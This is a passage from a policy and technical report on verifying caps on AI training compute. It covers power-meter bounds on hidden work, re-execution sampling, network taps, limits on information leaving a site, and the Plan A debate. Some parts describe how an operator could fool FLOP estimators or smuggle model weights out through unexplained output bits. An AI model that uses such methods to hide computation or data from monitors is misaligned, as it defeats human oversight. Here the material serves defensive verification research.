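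It is more convenient to express everything as a share of the machine's capacity, meaning its peak speed in the declared format multiplied by the length of the period. The declared work as a share of capacity is the *declared utilisation*, h. The limit that the energy reading puts on hidden work is then a straight line:

energy limit = s × h + b

Here s is the uncertainty in the energy of a declared operation, divided by the lowest energy of a hidden one. The other constant, b, is the uncertainty in the overhead power, divided by the power that the lowest-energy hidden operations would need at the declared format's peak rate. The line slopes upwards because the more declared work there is, the more energy the monitor has to accept without an explanation.

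Hidden work also needs time on the machine. The declared work takes up at least a share h of the period, even at peak speed, which leaves at most 1 − h. If the hidden work uses a faster number format, it can fit more operations into that time. The ratio of the two formats' peak speeds is γ, so:

time limit = γ × (1 − h)

The hidden work has to satisfy both limits, and β is therefore the smaller of the two. As the declared utilisation rises, the energy limit rises and the time limit falls. β is largest where they are equal:

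s × h + b = γ × (1 − h)

Solving for h gives (γ − b) ÷ (s + γ). Putting that back into either limit gives the worst case, β*:

β* = γ × (s + b) ÷ (s + γ)

Once a monitor has confirmed a declaration, it can use the value of β for the h in that declaration. A cap written in advance should use β*, because the operator chooses how much work to declare.

### The result for an A100

Kimpson and colleagues assume that declared work runs in 16-bit floating point and hidden work in 8-bit integers, the fastest and most energy-efficient of the five formats they tested.

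| Quantity | Value on the A100 |
|---|---|
| Energy per declared operation | 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules |
| Lowest energy per hidden operation | 0.51 picojoules |
| Uncertainty in the overhead | 41.2 watts |
| Peak speed in the declared format | 312 × 10¹² operations per second |
| γ, the ratio of the peak speeds | 2 |

The calculation is short:

s = (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.14

b = 41.2 ÷ (0.51 × 10⁻¹² × 312 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.26

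β* = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) ÷ (2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16, at h ≈ 0.42

For example, one chip running at its 16-bit peak for an hour could perform 1.12 × 10¹⁸ operations. If the operator declares 42% of that, or 4.7 × 10¹⁷, the uncertainty of 1.09 picojoules per operation comes to about 515,000 joules. The 41.2-watt uncertainty in the overhead adds 148,000 joules over the hour. The monitor therefore has to tolerate about 664,000 joules that it can't attribute, which is enough for 1.3 × 10¹⁸ hidden operations at 0.51 picojoules each.

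The time limit gives the same answer. The declared work takes at least 25 minutes, which leaves about 35 minutes for other work. At its 8-bit peak of 624 trillion operations per second, the chip can perform 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations in that time.

β can exceed one because it compares 8-bit operations with a capacity measured in 16-bit operations. The hidden work fits into 58% of the hour, but runs at twice the speed. If two 8-bit operations counted as one 16-bit operation, as they do in total processing performance, the hidden work would come to 58% of capacity. MIRI's draft treaty counts operations as executed if that gives the higher total, so there the full 1.16 would apply.

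The table shows how the two limits change with the declared utilisation:

| Declared utilisation (h) | Energy limit | Time limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Above 42%, the time limit is lower than the power limit, and the monitor can calculate it without a power meter, using only the chips' peak speeds and the confirmed declaration. The meter helps below 42%, especially when the operator claims that its chips are idle. Even then, the uncertainty in an idle A100's overhead is large enough to hide 8-bit work equal to 26% of the chip's 16-bit capacity.

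Well-tuned training runs reach 35 to 50% of peak speed, which puts them close to the worst case, with β between about 1.0 and 1.16. Their chips are usually busy the whole time, but run below peak speed because they wait for data. The monitor can't distinguish such a chip from one that did the declared work at full speed and then did other work.

Under this formula, halving the uncertainty in the overhead would lower β* only to about 1.10. Halving the range for declared operations would lower it to 0.87, and doubling the lowest energy of a hidden operation would lower it to 0.78. A better meter would not lower it, because the calculation already assumes a perfect one. Monitoring for longer wouldn't help either. It averages out random errors in the readings but doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the energy per operation, and the amount of work that could be hidden grows with the length of the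 period.

A figure of 1.16 is also better than a monitor would get from the meter alone, because it assumes the monitor has confirmed the number format. Without that confirmation, the energy per declared operation could be anywhere from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules. That range would raise s from 2.14 to about 37, and the energy reading would rule out almost nothing.

### Three calibration experiments

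The values for the A100 come from three experiments on a single chip. Each supplied one part of the formula.

In the experiment on declared work, the chip repeatedly multiplied two matrices with 2,048 rows and columns. Each multiplication takes 2 × 2,048³ operations, about 17 billion, so Kimpson and colleagues knew the exact count from the size of the matrices. They tested all 60 combinations of five number formats, two memory arrangements and six kinds of data. To vary the memory arrangement without changing the work, they either reused one pair of matrices, which mostly stayed in the chip's cache, or rotated through eight pairs, which the chip had to keep fetching from main memory. They ran each combination for about 1.5 seconds at a time and divided the energy used by the number of operations. The 16-bit combinations used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation.

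The overhead experiment measured the chip's power draw with no work running. It took five readings in each of five situations, including a cold chip with no program loaded and a chip that had just finished a heavy job. The lowest reading was 62.9 watts, from the cold chip. The highest was 96.2 watts, straight after the heavy job, and the power then fell to 76.5 watts as the chip settled. Kimpson and colleagues used the two extremes because an operator could leave a chip in either state and a meter doesn't show which. They widened the range by 5% at each end to allow for sensor error, which gives 59.8 to 101.0 watts, a spread of 41.2 watts. A more lenient method, based on the median for each situation, would have given a spread of 23.9 watts and lowered β* only slightly, to about 1.11.

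The experiment on hidden work had to measure how much energy one more operation adds on a machine that is already running, because the monitor needs that figure. A chip that is switched on draws some power whether or not it does anything extra. Dividing its total energy by its total operations would attribute part of this baseline to the hidden work and overstate the energy that work uses.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore fixed a period of ten seconds and a block of declared 16-bit work that kept the chip busy for 30% of it. They added extra work at six levels, starting from none, and left the chip idle for the rest of the period. They repeated each level five times in random order. The energy rose in an almost perfectly straight line with the extra work. The slope was 0.53 picojoules per operation for 8-bit extra work and 0.77 for 16-bit. Simple division would have given figures 0.26 to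 0.39 picojoules higher.

The formula uses 0.51, the lower end of the statistical uncertainty around 0.53. This is the cautious choice for a monitor, because the less energy each hidden operation uses, the more operations fit within the tolerated energy. The extra work in the experiment was multiplication by zeros, which uses the least energy and computes nothing useful, so real hidden training would use more energy per operation. With this and several other restrictions on the operator, Kimpson and colleagues bring the bound as low as 0.059.

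### Between 0.41 and 1.16

The formula sets every uncertainty to its worst value for the monitor at once: the declared work uses as little energy as possible, the overhead is at its lowest, and the hidden work is the least energy-intensive that the tests found. Nobody has shown that one chip can meet all three conditions in the same period, so 1.16 is an upper limit on the true worst case. A test schedule consistent with the meter's reading shows that the true ambiguity is at least 0.41.

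For hidden work in the formats tested, the true figure for an A100 therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. One reason to think it is below the top of the range is that real programs don't reach the published peak speeds. In the preprint's tests, the A100 reached 247 trillion operations per second in 16-bit format and 308 trillion in 8-bit, so the ratio γ was 1.25 instead of 2. With these speeds, β* falls to 0.91. Because the capacity it refers to is also smaller, the number of hidden operations falls by nearly 40%. But a better programmer might get closer to the published speeds, so a monitor shouldn't assume that the operator is limited to the speeds in these tests.

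Even an uncertainty of 0.41 is too large for many caps. At the hypothetical site with 10,000 H100s, the monitor had to rule out a secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP, about 4% of what the chips could do in 30 days at their 16-bit peak. If H100s behave at all like A100s, the uncertainty in the power reading is at least ten times too large to rule out such a run.

### How far the A100 figures carry

All the measurements come from one model of chip, the A100, which NVIDIA introduced in 2020. Kimpson and colleagues repeated the main ones on three more A100s and got the same values to within 2 or 3%, so results vary little between individual A100s. They could differ a lot on another model. The choice of number formats may also matter a lot, since the tests left out 4-bit arithmetic, which the A100 can do on integers. If hidden 4-bit operations ran at four times the 16-bit speed and the other values stayed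 the same, β* would be about 1.56. They would probably also use less energy, which would raise β* further.

The energy figures come from a counter on the chip rather than a meter on the cable. NVIDIA publishes no accuracy for this counter on the A100, and tests of the company's built-in power sensors give some reason for caution. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, checked the power readings of more than 70 NVIDIA chips against an external meter. On the A100 and H100, the sensor measures power only 25% of the time. Repeated runs of one program on an A100 produced readings from 80 to 200 watts, depending on which moments the sensor measured. Yang and colleagues also found that the error is about 5% of the reading, rather than the 5 watts stated in NVIDIA's documentation.

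It is unclear whether the energy counter has the same gaps. The calibration experiments ran steady, repetitive work for much longer than the sensor's cycle, so the moments it missed were probably much like those it measured. An operator trying to mislead such a sensor would vary the work so that they differed, which is another reason to put the monitor's instruments outside the chip. However, an external meter also picks up cooling and losses in power conversion, which add to the uncertainty in the overhead and so raise β.

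A more serious gap is that the main tests barely varied the clock speed. The computing centre didn't allow Kimpson and colleagues to set the clock, and the chip's own software kept it between 1,335 and 1,410 megahertz. The measured range for declared work therefore includes almost none of the variation that voltage can cause. An operator in charge of its own machines could set the clock freely. If voltage raised the top of the measured range by the assumed factor of 1.5, β* would be about 1.45, so the published figure of 1.16 may be too low for a real operator, even though the formula itself is conservative.

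There is also no bound yet for more than one chip. At a real site, thousands of chips share cooling and power supplies, and the operator decides how to divide the declared work among them. Kimpson and colleagues call it an open question how to handle this, so anyone who applies β to a whole site is assuming an answer.

The calculation also assumes that the declared work ran and that the declaration counts hardware operations. An operator that declared more work than it ran would free the time and energy allotted to the extra work for hidden computation.

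### Estimators and average errors

Other tests of power readings look much more encouraging. One researcher built an estimator that works out the model FLOP of a training run without seeing the code, using each chip's power, its memory activity and the traffic between chips. The hardware was a workstation with two V100s, the generation of NVIDIA data-centre chip before the A100.

The researcher ran 88 different small training jobs ten times each and calculated the true FLOP of each job from its code. The researcher then fitted the estimator to two-thirds of the jobs, tested it on the remaining third, and repeated this with 200 random splits. A simple formula using power alone had a median error of 12.9%. Adding the other two signals to the formula raised the error to 15.1%, while a small neural network using all three signals lowered it to 10.4%.

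An earlier version ran on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer that draws at most 25 watts. With 21 training jobs, its average error was 4.5%, but in 59% of the random divisions, its error exceeded 10% on at least one of the seven test jobs.

These results are consistent with a β of 0.41 or more, even though predicting FLOP from power to within about 10% seems to leave little room for hidden work. The 10% is an average or median error for particular collections of jobs, which contained only ordinary training jobs that kept the chips busy at least 80% of the time. All the V100 jobs used 16-bit arithmetic and all the Jetson jobs used 32-bit, which removed the largest source of variation in energy per operation. β, by contrast, covers everything the chip could have been doing within the measured ranges, including work that nobody would run except to deceive a monitor.

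A dishonest operator can also study the estimator and choose a job whose compute it will underestimate. The researcher tried several strategies for this on the V100s, and the strongest raised the median error to about 25%. In the worst case, the estimate was 41% too low (unrelated to the β of 0.41, which is a share of the machine's capacity). A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would then appear as 5.9 × 10²⁴, and a monitor that expected errors of around 10% would conclude that it was well below a limit of 10²⁵.

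Those tests don't establish a worst case either. The researcher tried a handful of strategies, played both the operator and the monitor, and assumed that nobody tampered with the on-chip sensors. Failed attempts to fool an estimator are reassuring, but a more determined opponent might find a strategy that does better. The formula for β gives an upper limit because it starts from the extremes of what the hardware can do, provided those extremes were measured correctly.

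The neural network had the lowest error on honest jobs but was the easiest estimator to mislead. It had learned patterns that happened to hold in ordinary training, and an operator can break those patterns on purpose. Anyone choosing an estimator for a treaty should therefore compare errors under attack as well as on honest jobs.

Estimators like these are still useful where a wrong estimate does little harm. A regulator with 50 sites to inspect could start with those whose estimates differ most from their declarations. It could also use an estimator to catch honest mistakes, such as a month of training accidentally left out of a developer's report. A close match between the estimate and the declaration should not, by itself, exempt a site from inspection.

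## Measurements that narrow the uncertainty

A monitor can combine its power meter with other checks. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much several of these checks would lower the worst-case bound, β*, for an A100. Each row of the table adds one check to those in the rows above it.

| Step | What it rests on | Usable today? | β* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the number format of the declared work | Observation | Only with the operator's cooperation | 1.16 |
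| Observe the clock speed and memory use | Observation | No | Not calculated |
| Re-execute the declared work to measure its energy | Observation, plus an assumed allowance for differences between chips | Not without the row above | 0.34 |
| Take hidden work to resemble two tested programs | Assumption | Needs no instrument | 0.071 |
| Take the overhead to be that of a chip in use | Assumption | Needs no instrument | 0.059 |

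The largest proportional drop, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from an assumption about the operator and not from anything the monitor measures.

### Repeating the declared work

If the monitor could not confirm the number format, β* would be about 1.9 instead of 1.16, close to its ceiling of 2 (the ratio of the A100's 8-bit speed to its 16-bit speed). To confirm the format, the monitor needs the operator's code and some evidence that the code ran.

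Re-execution can supply that evidence and also show how much energy the work should have used. The monitor runs the declared work on its own chips, with the original data, and measures the energy per operation. This narrows the uncertainty from the whole range of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules to the difference between the monitor's chips and the operator's. The monitor has to trust its own chips and meter, but not the operator's hardware.

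The 2 to 3% difference between individual A100s comes to 0.02 to 0.04 picojoules per operation. Kimpson and colleagues assume a gap of 0.05 picojoules, which gives the β* of 0.34 in the table. Nobody has measured the gap between different types of chip. If it were 0.2 picojoules, β* would be about 0.54.

These figures all assume that the monitor knows the clock speed of the operator's chips, since the accompanying voltage could change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5. Suppose the monitor's chips use 2.19 picojoules per operation at their fastest setting. The operator's chips might have used only 1.46 picojoules for the same work at a slower setting. The monitor would then have to tolerate a gap of 0.73 picojoules instead of 0.05, and the formula would give a β* of about 1.

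Kimpson and colleagues also arrive at about 1, and conclude that re-execution then adds almost nothing beyond confirming the format. This slightly understates the gain, because the starting point was about 1.45, not 1.16, when the full effect of voltage is included. From either starting point, the operator could still hide about as much work as the machine's nominal capacity.

A monitor could learn the clock speed in three ways. The chip could report it through a tamper-resistant channel, the site could lock all its chips to one speed, or an antenna beside the rack could pick up the radiation that a circuit emits at its clock frequency. The antenna is the most attractive option for a rival state because it doesn't rely on the operator's chips. Once the monitor knew the clock speed, it could look up the voltage. None of these methods is ready for use. Until one is, a monitor should use re-execution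 to confirm that the declared work ran, but should not expect re-execution to make the power reading much more informative.

### Assumptions about the hidden work

Kimpson and colleagues replaced the multiplication by zeros with more realistic hidden work. They converted one layer of the language model Pythia-6.9B to 8-bit arithmetic and ran it on real text. The two versions they tested used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, about five times as much as multiplying by zeros. The same unexplained energy could therefore power only about a fifth as many operations, which lowers β* to 0.071.

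But two versions of one layer can't show how little energy other useful programs might need, and Kimpson and colleagues don't claim otherwise. A treaty that used the 0.071 figure would depend on the operator not finding a more efficient program.

A milder assumption is that anyone training a frontier model in secret would use 16-bit arithmetic. This lowers β* from 1.16 to 0.66, or from 0.34 to 0.23 if the monitor has also re-executed the work at a known clock speed. The assumption may not hold for long, because chip designers keep improving shorter number formats.

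The assumption about overhead is easier to defend, because a chip that spends the whole period on declared and hidden work is never in the cold, unloaded state that gave the lowest reading. Excluding readings from that state narrows the uncertainty from 41.2 to 31.3 watts. If the monitor could read the overhead directly through a trusted on-site channel, only about 8.5 watts of meter error would remain, and β* would fall to 0.030.

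The formula gives about 0.14 with that reading and re-execution at a known clock speed, but no assumption about the hidden work. This is the better figure for a cautious monitor to plan with, although the instruments it requires don't exist yet.

Even the lowest of these values can be too high. At the hypothetical site with 10,000 H100s, the monitor had to rule out a secret run of 10²⁴ operations, but 0.059 of the site's 16-bit capacity over 30 days is about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations. A value of 0.030 would be just low enough, at about 7.7 × 10²³. Both calculations assume that results for a single A100 apply to a whole site of H100s.

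### How many records to check

Repeating all the declared work would take a data centre as large as the operator's, so the monitor repeats a random sample. If a share p of the operator's records is false, and the monitor checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that one check finds nothing wrong is (1 − p), and the chance that all n checks find nothing wrong is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the 10,000-chip site, a secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use about 8% of the chip-hours. If each record covers the same number of chip-hours and the operator has declared the secret run as something else, ten checks have a 57% chance of finding at least one false record, and 36 checks have a 95% chance.

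| Share of false records | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 8% (the secret run at a 10,000-chip site) | 36 |
| 0.8% (the same run at a 100,000-chip site) | 373 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the number of records. A sample of 373 is as informative about a billion records as about a million, which is why re-execution can be practical at very large sites. Cankaya concludes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that sampling becomes useful once a monitor can run hundreds to thousands of checks per audit.

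Repeating audits also raises the chance of catching a violation. If each quarterly audit has only a 30% chance of catching one, an operator that cheats continuously for three years has a 99% chance of getting caught. Cankaya argues that this favours the monitor, because a state that wants to stay in an agreement while breaking it has to avoid detection every time.

The formula assumes that a check detects every false record and never flags an honest one. If honest records fail 0.1% of the time because of technical faults, an audit of 373 records has a 31% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The parties therefore need an agreed procedure for investigating a failed check before anyone calls it a violation.

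Sampling also can't find work that appears in no record. The monitor needs some other way to make sure that the records are complete.

### Network taps and committed records

One way to do this is to record everything that passes between the computers and the outside world. A *network tap* is a device that copies the traffic on a cable. In Cankaya's design, a working draft from MIRI, taps and replay work together as follows:

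1. A splitter on the optical cable copies all traffic entering or leaving a group of servers to the tap.
2. The tap converts each batch of traffic into a *hash*, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if any part of the traffic changed. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the traffic.
3. The tap sends the hashes to the monitor over a fibre that the operator can also read. The operator calculates the same hashes from its own copy, to make sure the tap sent nothing else.
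4. The operator stores the traffic, or keeps what it needs to reproduce it, and writes a list of what each part was, such as the answer to a certain request.
5. Later, the monitor chooses hashes at random and asks for the traffic behind them.
6. The operator feeds that traffic into an isolated group of computers inside its own data centre. The operator, the monitor and a third party each supply some of these computers, which check the traffic against the hashes and the operator's list.
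7. Each party's computers repeat the declared work and compare the result with the recorded output. They also check whether the agreement allows the work.
8. If the computers agree, they release a very short result. If they found no problem, it might contain only the hashes they checked.

The hashes commit the operator to its records before it knows which ones the monitor will choose. An operator that can't produce the matching traffic fails the check. If the repeated work gives a different output, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, so the parties investigate. They also investigate if the computers give different results, and no result leaves the room.

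Neither side has to trust the other's chips. Both rely on simple parts they can inspect, such as the glass splitters and devices that let light through in only one direction. For the heavy arithmetic in step 7, a party can use AI chips it doesn't trust. A small trusted device gives the chips the inputs but not the expected output, then compares their output with the expected one itself, so a compromised chip can't simply return the answer the operator declared.

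Cankaya wants a system that existing data centres could install within weeks or months, for less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the cost of the monitored hardware. Many of the parts are already on sale. Deutsche Börse, for example, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its Frankfurt exchange. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues expect a demonstration of their tap design to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts.

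But nobody has built the complete system or tested it against a hostile state. It also depends on guards, cameras and inspections to make sure all traffic goes through the taps. Cankaya describes the analysis of possible threats as underdeveloped and asks security experts to point out mistakes.

The design suits data centres that serve customers better than those that train models. A group of a few hundred chips can answer requests without exchanging much data with the rest of the site, so taps around the group capture the questions and answers. In training, far more data passes between groups, so the monitor would have to treat the whole cluster as one group or put taps on the fast internal network. Baker and colleagues note that capturing all communication between individual chips would require changing hardware next to the chip or in the same package.

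For a compute cap, the main gain is evidence that the declared work ran, which β assumes. Replay also shows how many chip-hours that work needed, so the monitor can subtract them from the total. The taps do not count operations whose results never leave the servers.

### Limiting the information that leaves

That gap matters less if hidden results are of little use inside the building. A design presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, therefore limits how much unexplained information can leave the machines. It has four steps:

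1. The operator isolates its computers so that all their traffic passes through a device belonging to the monitor.
2. The device records commitments to the encrypted traffic, as the hashes do in Cankaya's design.
3. The monitor periodically chooses an output at random.
4. The operator has to show that a permitted computation, starting from the recorded inputs, would have predicted that output well.

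The better the permitted computation predicts the recorded output, the less room the output has for the results of other work. If the computation gave a recorded token a probability of one half, the token could carry one bit of unexplained information. At a probability of 99%, it could carry about 0.014 bits.

For example, a secretly trained model with a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each is 8 × 10¹² bits long. If a site sends out a million tokens per second, sending the model out in those tokens could take about 93 days at one unexplained bit per token, but would take more than 17 years at 0.0145 bits per token.

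This approach tolerates small differences between the original output and the repeated one, because the monitor can include them in the bound. The operator can keep its data confidential by repeating the work inside an enclosure that the monitor controls, by letting the monitor repeat it inside an enclosure that the operator controls, or by providing a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a computation produced a certain output without revealing the private data it used. Neither side has to trust the other's hardware. The design has not been built, but it includes a plan for a prototype.

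Under a limit on outgoing information, an operator could still exceed a cap on operations, but would struggle to get a large model out of the building. If the agreement collapsed, the operator could stop the monitoring and take the model. A discovery that fits in a few sentences would be much harder to contain than a trillion parameters. The limit is therefore a good substitute for a compute cap if the aim is to stop anyone using a secretly trained model while monitoring continues, but a weaker one if the aim is to stop the training itself.

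Periodically wiping the servers' memory could reduce the risk of a stored model. The monitor fills the memory with random data, then asks the servers to return randomly chosen parts of it within a time limit. A machine can answer in time only if it holds the data, which leaves no room for anything else. Cankaya expects this to take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their solid-state drives.

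### Readings from the chips themselves

On-chip telemetry costs much less than any of these systems. NVIDIA's data-centre chips already report their power draw, clock speed, temperature, memory use and data transfers. Software can collect these figures once a second with almost no effect on the work, and without reading the model or its data. In 2026, Rahman and Tajdari used such readings to tell training from other activity, with 98.2% accuracy when the operator was honest.

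The objection, as with utilisation counters, is that the operator controls the chips. The operator can also change the workload so that even accurate readings are misleading. Kimpson and colleagues note that existing classifiers become less accurate when an operator disguises its work.

Chip makers could strengthen the reporting with *secure boot*, a feature that is supposed to let a chip run only approved system software. That software could then sign a record of every job. Baker and colleagues expect this approach to give the most detailed view of what chips do, and possibly the smallest errors eventually. Cooperating parties already use some of the technology. For example, the UK AI Security Institute has used security features built into chips to test confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined.

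Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips would withstand attacks by a determined state. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. The monitor would also have to trust the companies that designed and made the chips. Nobody can repair a flaw in the silicon after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Telemetry is still worth collecting. Under a 2026 proposal, publicly funded computing centres would publish readings from jobs whose content is known, starting with Switzerland's Alps cluster, which has more than 10,000 NVIDIA chips. Researchers could use the readings to learn what honest work looks like and to test better instruments. The proposal lists two weaknesses: the operators who volunteer would be the ones nobody is worried about, and governments might use a voluntary scheme as an excuse to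 do nothing more.

### Checking one channel against another

The usual reply to these objections is that no single channel has to be reliable if each one can expose errors in the others. Suppose a chip reports that it is idle while an external meter shows it drawing 300 watts. In the A100 tests, idle chips drew at most about 100 watts, so the monitor would know that at least one reading was wrong, but not which. An antenna that measured clock speed could check the speed the chip reports, and would also make re-execution much more useful.

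Baker and colleagues develop this idea into six layers, each of which could eventually verify compliance by itself:

| Layer | What it can reveal | What the monitor depends on | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Code, data and models used | The chip's designers and manufacturers | Exists, but probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Data exchanged between chips or servers | The taps and the computers that analyse the records | Needs development and hostile testing |
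| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Physical signs of computation | The sensors and a trusted cluster for re-execution | Sensors exist, but the analysis is incomplete |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff report | Staff who know and are willing to speak | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | The interviewers' ability to notice lies | Could start soon |
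| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, human sources | The monitor's own agencies | In use for other purposes |

As with sampling, if three layers each have a 60% chance of detecting a violation and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one detects it is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If all three depend on the same guards to keep unauthorised equipment out, they may fail together, and the chance could be little better than 60%. Taps and sensors both need physical security inside the operator's building, so they are less independent of each other than either is of a whistleblower. Each layer also adds false alarms.

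More sensors make the estimates more precise but raise the cost. Baker and colleagues think that keeping errors small might require one sensor or tap for every data-centre AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices. One per rack would be much cheaper but less precise. They expect off-chip methods, even at their best, to suit agreements that can tolerate some undeclared computing. As algorithms improve, a dangerous model will take less compute, so agreements will be able to tolerate less undeclared computing.

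They expect that an operator could probably get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until much more research and testing has been done. An agreement that started today would therefore depend heavily on people, even though nobody can calculate a β for an interview.

### The argument over Plan A

Several of these methods appear in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Part of its verification scheme would let data centres answer customers' requests while preventing them from training models. In 2026 the scheme led to a public argument about whether its checks are practical.

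Its simplest measure is to remove the fast network between racks, which training normally needs and answering requests mostly doesn't. An inspector can confirm the removal by looking at the cables. The remaining, slower network would then need a speed limit. At 10 megabytes per second per rack, sending one full 8-bit update to a trillion-parameter model would take about 28 hours. One critic warned that training methods that need less communication could reduce the delay, perhaps to a tenfold slowdown by a rough estimate. Few data exist on how well such methods work at the largest scale.

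Plan A relies on taps and replay for a more precise check, and the critic's main concern was confidentiality. If the monitor trusts the computer that repeats the work, that computer has access to the operator's code and its customers' conversations. Limiting its outgoing data to 1,000 bits per second would protect a trillion-parameter model, which would take about 250 years to send out, but might not protect a valuable algorithm, which may be only a few lines long. A contributor to the plan agreed that this could be a problem, especially for states that want more secrecy than the plan assumes, since the plan makes much of this information open by default.

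A method by Reuter and colleagues might avoid the problem. The operator would have to divide its work into small pieces and show that it can reproduce each output from a fixed model, a small amount of input and a limited amount of computation. The monitor could then check the size of each piece without reading its contents. An ordinary answer needs about 2 megabytes of input per million tokens. One of the researchers estimated that any large training run would exceed the limit on data or computation by a factor of a million or more. The critic found the method promising but hadn't yet established whether it works.

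The accuracy of replay is also disputed, because chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. Cankaya argues that replay can still be exact if the operator records the type of chip, the model, the software versions, how the work is divided between chips and the number of requests processed together. Only the last of these, a single number, changes during normal operation. Cankaya has demonstrated exact replay for a model with four billion parameters.

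A sceptic replied that one demonstration is far from showing that the method would work across a whole data centre. Every software library, compiler and data pipeline would have to behave predictably, and any update could break the match, so the operator would have to freeze its software or retest it after each change. Another participant pointed out that some developers already accept such restrictions in training, and that DeepSeek reports a minimal loss of speed and Thinking Machines a loss of about 5%. Based on these figures, the loss of speed seems tolerable, but the maintenance problem remains, and it is still unproven that a rival's computers could reproduce the results. Accepting a small mismatch and limiting the information it could carry, as the ICML design does, looks more practical than requiring a perfect match everywhere.

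Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid most of the confidentiality problem, but they take much longer than the original computation. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds on one A100 to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. At 40% utilisation, the processing would take less than half a second. Proving only a sample of requests makes this practical. A hundred A100s could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If none failed, the monitoring party could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules.

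In tests on tiny models, the critic of Plan A measured a much higher overhead, over a million times the original computation. Part of the difference is that the critic's proofs covered the chip's exact rounding, while the faster system proves a whole-number version of the calculation. In the critic's tests, whole-number proofs were about ten times faster but left around 0.3 bits of unexplained information per token. At the example site, with a million tokens per second, that would be enough to send out the weights of a trillion-parameter model in about ten months.

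The critic argued that a data centre that set aside 0.1% of its compute could prove one token in every billion, even if proving a token took a million times as much compute as generating it. The critic first estimated that this would leave a few gigabytes of unexplained information, then corrected the figure to tens of terabytes and still considered it acceptable. That seems too high for a rule against secret training, since a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter takes up only one terabyte.

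The contributor to Plan A had also heard from specialists that a proof must cover every earlier token in a conversation, which could multiply the computation required by another 10,000. The critic disagreed, because the operator could commit to the intermediate results for those tokens and prove only the latest step. The participants did not settle this. The contributor added that flaws in some existing proof systems have allowed users to prove false statements without anyone noticing, so a monitor would have to test the proof software as carefully as it tests a meter.

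## Indirect limits in nuclear plants, emissions control and nuclear-test treaties

Governments enforced limits on quantities that no instrument reads directly long before anyone proposed a compute cap. The licence of an American nuclear plant limits the heat its reactor produces, which engineers calculate from the flow and temperature of water. Coal-fired plants need an allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emit, which they calculate from separate readings of gas concentration and flow. From 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union limited the size of their underground nuclear tests, which each side had to estimate from seismic waves. In each case somebody had to decide how much error to accept and who should bear its consequences.

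### Reactor power

The two reactors at Byron, a nuclear plant in Illinois, each had a licensed limit of 3,586.6 megawatts of heat in the early 2000s. Hot water from the reactor passes through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water called *feedwater*. Leaving out some small corrections, engineers calculate the reactor's power as follows:

thermal power = feedwater flow × (energy per kilogram of steam − energy per kilogram of feedwater)

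In a reactor of this size, about 2,000 kilograms of feedwater flow through every second, and each kilogram absorbs about 1.79 megajoules, giving a power of about 3,580 megawatts. Anyone who knows the temperature and pressure can look up the energy values in published tables. The flow is harder to measure, and a 1% error in it produces a 1% error in the power, or about 36 megawatts.

US rules have long allowed for error in measuring a reactor's power by requiring a fixed margin. A plant's operator has to show that emergency cooling would protect the fuel if a large pipe broke. Appendix K of the federal reactor regulations traditionally required this analysis to assume that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power when the accident began. If the instruments show 100%, the reading can therefore be wrong by up to 2% and the reactor will still be within the conditions that the analysis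 covers.

In 2000 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began letting plants use a smaller allowance for measurement error if they could prove that their instruments were more accurate. Byron and its sister plant, Braidwood, applied for power increases, citing new ultrasonic flow meters. NS Energy reports that the NRC approved the increases on 10 February 2014.

| Each Byron or Braidwood reactor | Before | After |
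|---|---|---|
| Licensed power | 3,586.6 MW | 3,645 MW |
| 102% of the original limit | 3,658.3 MW | 3,658.3 MW |
| Room for measurement error | 71.7 MW (2%) | 13.3 MW (0.4%) |

The better meters let each reactor produce 58 megawatts more heat while staying under the same ceiling. The NRC can also reverse such an increase. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the NRC raised the Fort Calhoun plant's limit from 1,500 to 1,524 megawatts in January 2004, then restored the old limit in May because of doubts about the flow meter.

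### From safety limit to setpoint

A reactor also has instruments that shut it down automatically. The rule for their settings, 10 CFR 50.36 (eCFR, *Technical specifications*), starts from *safety limits* on important variables, which protect physical barriers such as the metal tubes around the fuel. The plant must then choose settings that will correct a problem before the reactor reaches a safety limit.

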